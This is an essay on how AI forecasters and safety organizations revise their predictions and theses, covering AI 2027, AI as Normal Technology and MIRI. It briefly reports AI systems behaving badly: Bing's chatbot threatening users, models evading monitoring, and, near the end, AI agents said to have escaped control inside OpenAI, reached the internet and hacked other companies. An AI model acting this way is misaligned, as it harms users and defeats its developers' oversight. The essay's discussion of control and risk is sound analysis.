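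Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded to test drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 onward, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance on a public website, only 2 of 25 trials (8%) reported a significant benefit.

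Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods, so they could not prove that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart treatment had improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add much. But neither industry sponsorship nor the use of placebos explained the difference, and 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without registration, researchers could have presented some of those benefits as the main result.

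The benefit of registration in medicine probably came from naming one main outcome, not just from writing predictions down. The AI Futures Project has not quite done this. In February 2026 it listed measures to watch for the rest of the year, including the *time horizon* on coding tasks, which METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the group's 2025 model implied a time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026 if reality kept pace with the scenario. Its newer model implied about a year, which is longer by a factor of about 17, or four doublings. A result of three weeks would therefore be on schedule under the 2025 model but more than a year behind under the newer one.

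The group had earlier shared an incorrect graph of its 2025 time horizon forecast. Progress in 2025 ran at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model.

### Why the dates moved later in 2025

An outside critique was one cause. In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long attack on the model behind the scenario's dates. A main target was the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

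T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This total can never exceed 10T, however many doublings AI still needs. Suppose the first doubling takes five months. An AI 12 doublings short of the goal will reach it in 36 months. One with a time horizon 1,000 times shorter needs about 22 doublings and will reach it in 45 months. With ordinary exponential growth, the weaker AI would take 50 months longer than the stronger one instead of nine. The arrival date therefore depends surprisingly little on how good AI is today, even though the model is supposed to rest on measurements.

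The AI Futures Project has a reasonable argument for some such curve. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the trend must eventually shoot upward. But this does not show that the acceleration has begun, or that 10% is the right figure.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted that titotal had found a few mistakes, promised to fix most of them, and paid a $500 bounty. They disagreed that the critique undermined their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Progress in 2026 has made that conclusion look more credible than the model they used to reach it.

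Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July, citing corrections to the model and an experiment by METR. METR had randomly allowed or forbidden 16 experienced programmers to use AI tools on their own projects. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The AI Futures Project did not know this result when it wrote the scenario. When discussing the grading, it said its estimate of AI's benefit to research in late 2025 was about what it had previously assumed for early 2025.

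The biggest shift came from the group's own remodelling. In December 2025 it released a new model that put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the old one. Lifland's version accounts for a five-year difference as follows:

| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before full coding automation | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |
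| New parameter estimates | About 1 year, including 0.6 from slower time horizon growth than expected |

Only 0.6 of the five years, or 12%, came directly from a measured trend that fell short of the forecast. Most of the rest came from rethinking, including the discovery that the old model had assumed, without anyone noticing, that software improvements never get harder to find. Publishing the first model in detail let other people find faults with it. But few of the scenario's predictions had come due by the December revision, so a registered forecast did not force it.

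In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought people who worked on AI safety were biased toward them, and he expected AGI around 2060. By mid-2024 his median was 2035. He has forgotten exactly why he moved it from 2038 to 2035, but thinks it was partly because he was spending a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines. Few forecasters keep a record that would let them notice this kind of influence.

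### A change condition that worked

In December 2025, Kokotajlo said what would change his forecast dates. He would expect AGI sooner if benchmark trends continued at their current pace or accelerated. Revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would also count in favour of shorter timelines, while twofold or less would count against them. He wanted better data on how much AI speeds up coding and said he might rebuild the model around it. These were good conditions for revising a forecast because they could move it earlier or later, and some included numbers and a date.

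Three months later Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to new METR data. He had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months and now thought 4 months was more likely. In August the group also added coding speed and revenue to the model, much as he had said it might.

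The April revision passes the three tests of causation fairly well. Kokotajlo had announced the condition, he attributed the revision to the evidence it specified, and the main rival explanation is that AI was improving quickly, which is what the condition was meant to detect. The revision is better evidence that a safeguard worked than Karnofsky's reversal or the essay contests, although this safeguard only had to change a date.

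Some of the change also came from Kokotajlo's judgement about a threshold that had not been part of any condition. He reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this removes log₂(3), or 1.6, doublings and brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the total shift.

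He had also written in December that private information pushed him toward earlier dates and that he expected his next update to go that way, but he left his median unchanged. A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates he expects to hold later, so he should already have raised his probability of early AGI, unless a smaller chance of a large move toward later dates balanced the expected one.

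### The surprise of November 2026

In August, three methods of forecasting when an automated coder would arrive gave similar dates. One used time horizons, another revenue, and the third how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo treated the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the forecasters had chosen the inputs themselves, and they conceded they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had already looked at a simplified version of one model. Agreement between three models is weaker evidence when the same people guess the inputs to all of them than when three independent teams do.

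METR reported in early November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group said plainly that its model had been wrong and moved its forecast dates much earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had seen an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. He and his co-authors now expected one in 2027.

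A miss of this size should damage confidence in a model. Suppose the authors had been 80% sure that theirs was roughly right, and that a rival model had given the same event a 40% chance. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is simple:

(0.80 × 0.04) / (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.29

Their confidence should fall from 80% to 29% in theory, but by less in practice, because METR estimated the speed-up rather than measuring it directly. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

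Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the group reacted too strongly. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to suspect that more computing power for experiments explained much of Anthropic's acceleration. He also argues that even if AI soon automates AI research, this would be little evidence of whether it will then surpass experts in every other field, where new data may be slow to collect. People with long timelines usually doubt that second step, and METR did not study it. His argument weakens the forecast for AGI much more than the forecast for automated research.

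The speed-up from AI, a neglected weak point in the scenario, had become central to the forecast. In February it was far behind schedule, though this didn't show in the average pace. By the group's estimate, it was five months ahead of schedule in November.

### Forecasts that a slowdown would cancel

In August 2026 the group decided that its forecasts would describe what happens if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". Until then, its supporting documents had implied that it allowed for government intervention, while some authors assumed there would be none. The new rule removes that confusion and suits legislators who are deciding whether to slow AI down and want to know what will happen if they don't.

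But it makes the forecasts harder to score. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the group can say that the forecast was wrong, or that a law, a safety review or a company's caution slowed development, so the condition no longer held. The November forecast has a similar exception for any "substantial deliberate slowdown". The group is campaigning for such a slowdown, so its forecasts would no longer apply if the campaign succeeded. The group could limit the problem by defining in advance what counts as a slowdown, for instance a pause of at least three months at two of the leading companies, and by publishing an unconditional forecast beside the conditional one.

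### Whether a new date changed the advice

The group's list of publications makes it possible to compare its policy work before and after each revision.

| Revision | Direction | Policy work before | Policy work after |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Later | *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, three weeks earlier | No new proposal for six months |
| April 2026 | Earlier | As above | *AI 2040: Plan A* in July and *How to pace the US frontier* in early August |
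| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | The July and August proposals | Kokotajlo's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September |
| November 2026 | Much earlier | The proposals and the testimony | A call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement |

The December revision moved the model's forecast for full coding automation years later, but the group did not withdraw or soften its advice. A month later, it wrote that it still believed, as it had in April 2025, that superintelligence "might be built soon" and that people should prepare for this. In November, it had also published a joint text with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote AI as Normal Technology, without giving up that view.

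The April revision probably did not cause the more ambitious proposals that followed in summer 2026. The AI Futures Project was already writing its next big scenario when it announced the new dates, and it delayed its next forecast to finish *Plan A*, which it called the "least bad plan" it knew of.

November is the clearest case of a date affecting the advice. Lifland and colleagues wrote that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is extremely urgent to pause or slow frontier development. The new date therefore changed at least how soon they want companies to act. The change in strategy was modest, because the international agreement came from *Plan A* and the August proposals had already covered slowing the leading US companies.

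The group did not relax its advice when its dates moved later, though a much earlier date made the advice more demanding. This can be rational, because preparations for AGI take years and are worth starting whether the median is 2028 or 2031. But the same argument would hold for a median of 2035 or 2040, and none of the group's revised dates is late enough to make its proposals unnecessary. A forecast can therefore turn out to be wrong about timing without giving the group a reason to change its recommendations.

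The forecasts test the group's view of the danger even less. Nearly everything it has scored concerns what AI can do, how much money it makes, or how much computing power it uses. The closest it came to a graded prediction about control was that there would be no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening its users in 2023. The group named a possible counterexample, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, but could not decide whether it counted, since users had partly provoked it. The group could test the thesis itself with a dated forecast of how often leading models will try to evade monitoring in a standard test, giving one figure that would make it more worried and another that would make it less worried.

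## AI as Normal Technology: the same test for a low-risk thesis

Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades.

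The essay quickly became the most influential work either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it, began expanding it into a book for publication in 2027, and in November 2026 announced a nonprofit with Rishi Bommasani, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). The bottlenecks are the slow human and organizational steps between a new AI capability and its effects on society. If AI removed them, the lab's name would no longer make sense, just as PauseAI's wouldn't if AI turned out to be safe. The audience may add to the pressure to keep the thesis. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and its author admits to wanting the same.

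### Two arguments under one name

The thesis combines an argument about the economy with an argument about danger. The economic argument is that a new AI method has no effect until companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor gave some evidence that this process is slow. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

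Kapoor and Narayanan start from the idea that a capable system can do catastrophic harm only if it also gains power. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, and want to use audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdowns to stop those capabilities from turning into power. People who expect superintelligence usually consider this hopeless and work on alignment instead. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

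Slow adoption does little to support this second argument, because criminals can misuse AI without waiting for companies to reorganize. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point in May 2026, in a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their economic argument, since US growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, but thought AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government intervention. Kapoor and Narayanan could therefore be right about jobs for ten years and still be wrong about the risk.

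### What would count against the thesis

The original essay described what its authors saw as the median outcome. They did not give probabilities, but they tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They added several claims and conditions later in 2025.

| Claim | What would count against it, by the authors' account | Date or number |
|---|---|---|
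| AI's large economic effects will take decades | AI agents reaching the capabilities needed for major real-world effects would put the claim under more strain | "Decades", with no rate of adoption |
| People can control AI without solving alignment | Superhuman persuasion would make control harder | None |
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests | AI doing either | No date or margin |
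| AI that improves itself will not lead to superintelligence | If AI achieves such self-improvement, the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong | No date or definition |
| Strong AGI will not arrive within a decade | Its development and deployment | Late 2035 |
| People will outperform the best AI at many jobs | AI overtaking them | At least 50 years |

The condition about self-improvement appeared in a footnote to the September guide. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had been surprised that the essay barely mentioned self-improvement, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they should have been more explicit. They kept their view, but his criticism led them to say what would make them doubt it.

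The footnote in *AI as Normal Technology* does not say how much successful AI self-improvement should lower confidence in the thesis, so nobody can work out how much confidence should rise if no such self-improvement appears. It also does not define success. In November 2026, METR found that AI was responsible for most of a large acceleration in Anthropic's progress. AI is helping to improve AI, but people still direct the research, and without a definition it is unclear whether this counts as success.

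Narayanan and Kapoor also rule out most AI news as evidence. Interest in their essay rose in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. They told readers that a disappointing model was no reason to agree with them and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree. This is at least consistent, since they gave up favourable evidence too. But it leaves few events that could test the thesis before AI's effects on society appear.

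They even called the thesis "almost tautological", because it amounts to the claim that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but it doesn't imply that the effects will take decades or that people can keep control. An author who answers criticism of those bolder claims by pointing to the near-tautology will never have to give them up.

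### The forecasting prediction

The prediction about forecasting is the most likely to produce a clear result soon. Alexander, who disagrees with most of the essay, calls this prediction a great test case in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). In a recent seasonal tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, people took the top two places and an AI came third. On one scale, professional forecasters score about 35 and the best AI scores about 30. AI has been gaining 0.9 points a month, and at that rate it would catch up in about six months. Alexander expects a decisive answer by mid-2028.

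If AI's forecasting ability levels off near that of the best humans, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been right that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%, but he expects the advantage to look modest. He estimates that if a prediction market gave an event a 50% chance and the event then happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. Alexander would be excited by that improvement, but Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably deny that it was "meaningful", because they never said how large a margin would count.

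The human side of the comparison is also vague. The essay allows the human teams "simple automated tools", while the later guide counts mastery of tools, including AI, as part of human ability. If the team can use the AI it is competing against, the AI can hardly win. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the predictions needed more precision, which they could supply by naming a tournament, a date, the software the human team may use and the lead that would prove them wrong.

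"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, which is harder to test. The paper criticizes experiments in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily. By that standard, an AI that raised far more money than human fundraisers would not refute the prediction. The criticism is fair, because the danger is that AI could persuade someone to do something harmful. But researchers cannot ethically run the experiment that would settle the question, so the prediction may survive for lack of a test.

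### Common ground with the AI 2027 authors

In July 2025, Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* authors attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, then brought the two teams together and drafted a joint text. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

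The five authors defined *strong AGI* as AI that matches the best people at virtually everything but works faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI and that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. By 2027 or 2028, AI might outscore the best people on nearly every existing benchmark, yet none of them would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

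They also agreed on more about safety than their reputations suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that nobody should give current AI control over critical systems. All five wanted independent audits and thought rapid, secret AI progress could be catastrophic. On safety, they disagreed mainly about whether forms of control other than alignment would still work on strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor relied on them, while the other three, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expected them to fail.

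The text contains the clearest change condition that Narayanan and Kapoor have given. If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, "the normal technology view has failed and/or is no longer useful". This has a date and applies to the whole thesis. It also works in both directions, because the *AI 2027* authors thought strong AGI more likely than not in the same period. Suppose they give it a 60% chance by late 2035, and Narayanan and Kapoor give it 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much each result would count:

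If it arrives: 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 to 1 in favour of the *AI 2027* view

If it does not: 0.95 / 0.40 = 2.4 to 1 in favour of the normal technology view

We would learn much less before 2029. If one side gave strong AGI a 25% chance of arriving by then and the normal technology side gave it 1%, its absence would favour the normal technology view by only 0.99 / 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1.

Waiting for strong AGI is also a dangerous way to find out, because the condition is met only after companies have deployed the systems whose safety is in dispute. People may not agree that it has been met, since Narayanan and Kapoor had argued two months earlier that AGI would not necessarily be recognized once built. The two teams knew they needed earlier signs and said they were working on metrics to tell the two futures apart, but their joint text included none. One reader asked what observable evidence in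 the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, and whether AI would still be "normal" if it did 60–70% of the work in AI research while people supplied the ideas.

At least one of their shared expectations now looks wrong. They had written that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916. They criticized Google for withholding the code and the instructions, but saw the project as part of mounting evidence that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help. Because both teams held this expectation, its failure does not favour either.

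### The November 2026 essay

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) place themselves between two groups. One expects superintelligence to transform society regardless of what institutions do, and the other defends existing institutions against change. In medicine, for example, the first group might expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, while the second might answer that clinical trials will still take years. STABL wants to ask how the trials could become faster.

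| Subject | April to September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of AI's effects | Transformative, like electricity | Transformative |
| What limits their speed | Adoption and institutions | Human and organizational change, more than AI's capabilities |
| AI that automates AI research | Nowhere close, and not a crux | First item on the research agenda |
| What society needs | Resilience, without drastic policies | Resilience and "dramatic institutional change" |
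| Alignment | A limited role | One part of a broad set of defences |

The original essay already called AI's effects "transformative", so using the word now is not a concession. Kapoor and colleagues have not much changed their view of how fast those effects will arrive either. The biggest change is how much attention they give to automated AI research. They say they take it seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of explosive growth, and they want early warning if they are wrong. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first evaluation of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

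They plan to repeat the evaluation as models improve, which could give them the early test that the joint text lacked. For that, they would need to state beforehand how many accepted papers, of what quality and by what date, would lower their confidence in the thesis, and how far continued rejections would raise it.

The new essay is presented as a continuation of the April 2025 essay, and it links its claim about bottlenecks to that essay. Critics disagree about how much the original thesis claimed, and so how much of it there was to give up. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six substantial claims in the original, including slow adoption and control without alignment. A commenter in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* thinks the label is probably misleading, and that Narayanan expects AGI to take longer rather than never to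 arrive. On that reading, taking automated research more seriously changes only when he expects AGI.

The change is best classed as an informal estimate change, because the authors now take the possibility of automated AI research more seriously but never put a number on it. Founding a lab to measure it is also a strategy change. The thesis is unchanged, since they still hold that institutions set the pace and that people can manage the risks without relying mainly on alignment. No safeguard clearly caused the shift. Alexander's criticism had drawn attention to the subject, but the authors did not credit it when they announced the lab, and a year of rapid AI progress could easily explain the shift instead.

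However, the thesis now depends more on what governments do. In 2025, "AI as Normal Technology" argued that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policies. Kapoor and Narayanan now believe that adapting to AI requires dramatic institutional reform, and in May 2026 they complained that governments had been reluctant to invest in resilience. If the risk is manageable only with that investment, each year without it should make them more worried. They could turn this into a change condition by naming the defences they consider essential, setting a deadline for each, and saying how much they would raise their estimate of the risk if governments missed it.

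## MIRI's abandoned research programme and its move to policy

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who have so far kept their original thesis, MIRI completely changed the thesis it was founded on. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts this history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) and says the organization turned to alignment around 2003.

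### How the founding thesis fell

Yudkowsky explained the reversal in a series of essays in 2008. As Yudkowsky recalls in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, his original argument dated from 1997. Either life has a meaning or it does not. If it does, humans have failed for thousands of years to agree on what it is, so they need a superintelligence to find out. If it does not, every outcome is equally good, and building a superintelligence does no harm. Write m for the chance that life has a meaning and A for the advantage of building a superintelligence if it does:

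expected advantage = m × A + (1 − m) × 0

The second term is always zero, so building is the better choice however small m is. Under this argument, anyone who objected that a superintelligence might kill everyone had to be claiming either that killing everyone was right or that nothing was right, so every warning already had an answer.

In 2000 Yudkowsky noticed that people might prefer to stay alive even if life had no ultimate meaning, in which case the second term was not zero. He writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he did not dismiss this because he was a perfectionist and because he thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and presumably did not want to die. Donors usually make a thesis harder to drop, but here Yudkowsky's sense of duty to one of them helped him question it.

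The change still took two more years. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) was already working out how to design a benevolent AI, but he regarded this as insurance against an unlikely error. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he describes admitting a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and repairing his arguments each time. He still planned to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. Revising his estimate in small steps delayed the change of thesis, because no single step was big enough to make him rethink the plan.

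An outsider, Emil Gilliam, came close to the problem in 2002. He read a draft paper online and asked whether Yudkowsky's idea of AI was too similar to a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could not understand anything much more alien, and kept his view. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he changed his mind because of a science fiction story he was trying to write. The story involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought. Comparing this with evolution and human intelligence gave him the idea of an *optimization process*, which steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes that need not be good. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with computers that had no programs to run.

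None of the five safeguards was involved. Gilliam's criticism was uninvited, and Yudkowsky rejected it at the time. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he writes that he had gone six years without updating, partly because people in his field lost status if they admitted they were not ready to write code. His account is weak evidence about the details, since he wrote it years later, was unsure of the order of events, and had already been corrected once by people who were there.

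The reversal was also easier than it looks, because the institute was tiny and the new thesis gave it more reason to exist. Like Karnofsky's change of mind, it went from seeing AI risk as low to seeing it as high. A reader of the 2008 essay asked how much such a large past error had reduced Yudkowsky's confidence in his current thinking. The question is fair, since he had defended the opposite conclusion with equal energy.

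The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) points out that Yudkowsky made an early forecast that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". By the time the forecast failed, his institute had spent years on a different danger, so the failure did not threaten the institute's thesis.

### A programme with no published test of success

MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions alongside Agent Foundations, the mathematical work that had left most of Open Philanthropy's reviewers unimpressed a year earlier. Developers train modern AI by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors, and the result can work very well without anyone understanding it. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI wanted to find an alternative that would be transparent from the start, and planned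 to test its ideas by building software.

The goal was what Soares called "deconfusion", meaning that people can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now reason about clearly. This is a reasonable goal for early research, but progress toward it is hard to measure. Soares conceded that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument, with little support from working demonstrations. He said that many of his colleagues had an idea of which short-term achievements would indicate progress, but he did not publish a list. He did mention one open problem that could have been a milestone if it had been given a deadline, which was whether there is a reliable way to put an upper limit on how much optimization is going on inside a system.

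Outsiders could judge the research only by MIRI's general impressions of it. In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody on the team expected the research to die soon. The following May, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that research had "continued apace". In December 2019 MIRI still saw steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed".

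When Soares said the programme had "failed", he was speaking for himself and Yudkowsky, two of the three people whose ideas had started it. He meant that neither of them had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They also thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Many staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some people left MIRI, and others stayed to try to rescue the project.

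Without published criteria, outsiders cannot judge whether MIRI stopped too early or too late. But the people who had chosen the project ended it after about three years instead of escalating their commitment. Having enough money probably helped. Donors had supported MIRI well in 2020, so it skipped its usual winter fundraiser and did not have to ask for donations for a plan it had abandoned.

### What outsiders could not see

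The 2018 update also announced that MIRI would keep most of its research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. Soares argued that half-formed ideas were of little use to others and took time to explain. He also worried that insights into alignment might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. Researchers had told him they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to consider this risk before having an idea.

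Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less scientific feedback, find it harder to judge potential recruits, and give donors less information. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment was useful if only because it would show the effects of such a policy (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

Secrecy did not stop MIRI from noticing the failure, but it made the failure much less informative to everyone else. If MIRI's approach was sound and the problem was simply too hard, the failure is evidence that alignment is difficult. If MIRI managed the project badly, it says little about the danger. Suppose someone is 70% sure that alignment is extremely hard. They think an unconventional project like this would fail with probability 95% if it is and 80% if it is not, since most such projects fail anyway.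 These numbers are invented, but after the failure their confidence should be

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.73

An outsider who could read the work might find that it failed because of a fundamental obstacle, and revise these probabilities. For outsiders without access, the failure justifies a shift of at most about three percentage points. MIRI's later pessimism also rests on slow progress across the whole field, which outsiders can examine.

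MIRI adopted its policy of keeping research private partly because it feared speeding up a technology it considered deadly. That fear may have been justified, but the policy also kept critics from seeing some of the research that might have helped them test MIRI's thesis about the risk.

### From research to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI changed its strategy again in 2023, and Bourgon announced the change in January 2024. MIRI's first priority became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that aim, and research would probably come third.

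Bourgon gave two main reasons for the move to policy. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about politics. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of the year.

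Both reasons are specific and plausible, and they make the new strategy look like a response to evidence. They also resemble Karnofsky's explanation for his own reversal, since in both cases other people took AI risk more seriously than expected. But MIRI had not said beforehand what public reaction would make it change course, so it was not acting on a change condition.

The announcement included an objection from a staff member who thought MIRI was better suited to research in the medium to long term, and who expected persuading AI companies and scientists to achieve more than regulation in the next one to three years. Publishing this was unusually open, but the staff member disputed only the strategy and took the danger for granted. A poll of most of MIRI's researchers was similarly limited. Their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, and one person estimated 52, but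 the announcement gave no comparable figures for how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

The new strategy risked losing donors. At the end of 2024 MIRI said it did not know how many donors to its alignment research would also pay for policy and communications. It had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, so it could pursue the strategy while it found out.

| Period | Main strategy | View of the danger |
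|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | Create superintelligence quickly | Little or none, since greater intelligence brings greater morality |
| About 2003–2016 | Friendly AI, building communities, then Agent Foundations | Serious unless designers get the AI's goals right |
| 2017–2020 | New foundations for AI, mostly in private | AGI is a likely cause of catastrophe, but understanding it in time is "very possible" |
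| 2021–2022 | Search for a new plan | "Incredibly grim", in Yudkowsky's words |
| 2023 to January 2024 | Policy and communications | Extinction is the default, though the outlook is slightly less bleak than a year before |
| December 2024 onward | The same, with a book for the general public | Catastrophe is "extremely likely" unless governments halt frontier research |

### When MIRI would consider superintelligence safe to build

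MIRI does not want humanity to go without superintelligence forever, which Bourgon wrote would be an enormous tragedy. Its proposed halt would last until people's understanding of these systems, and their justified confidence in that understanding, had "drastically changed", and until they could keep the systems away from malicious or careless users. This is the closest MIRI has come to stating a condition for changing its thesis. MIRI identifies the right kind of evidence but does not specify a result, a measurement or a date.

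Bourgon recognized part of the problem when he wrote that regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to proceed. One alternative, which Soares had proposed, was to enhance human intelligence or copy human brains into computers, because success would be easier to recognize. Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should leave alignment to enhanced humans rather than attempt it at its current level of ability. Taken literally, this means they would distrust almost any solution from today's researchers.

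MIRI's later statements have not made the condition more precise. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) wrote that they expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like" today's understanding or methods. This wording allows a new method to change the forecast but gives no way to tell whether the method is different enough. In September 2025, MIRI (2025) considered a world in which one tightly controlled international project does all frontier research and every other project is banned. It thought the most likely result by far was still that everyone dies. In MIRI's view, then, ending the race between companies, which many people consider the main source of danger, would not be enough.

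The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares states the thesis in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A year after its release, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed how it had held up. They described AI agents that escaped control inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies. These incidents are relevant because they show AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. But neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had said beforehand how far a year without such incidents would lower his estimate.

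### Can any result count against the thesis?

Critics have long complained about this. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in 2010 that he had read widely in the institute's work, could not find a clear logical argument for its claim about the danger, and had to put one together himself. *The Problem* largely answers that complaint. It argues separately for four claims, so a critic can attack them one at a time: AI will not stop at human ability, a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, the goals will very likely be wrong, and this would be lethal.

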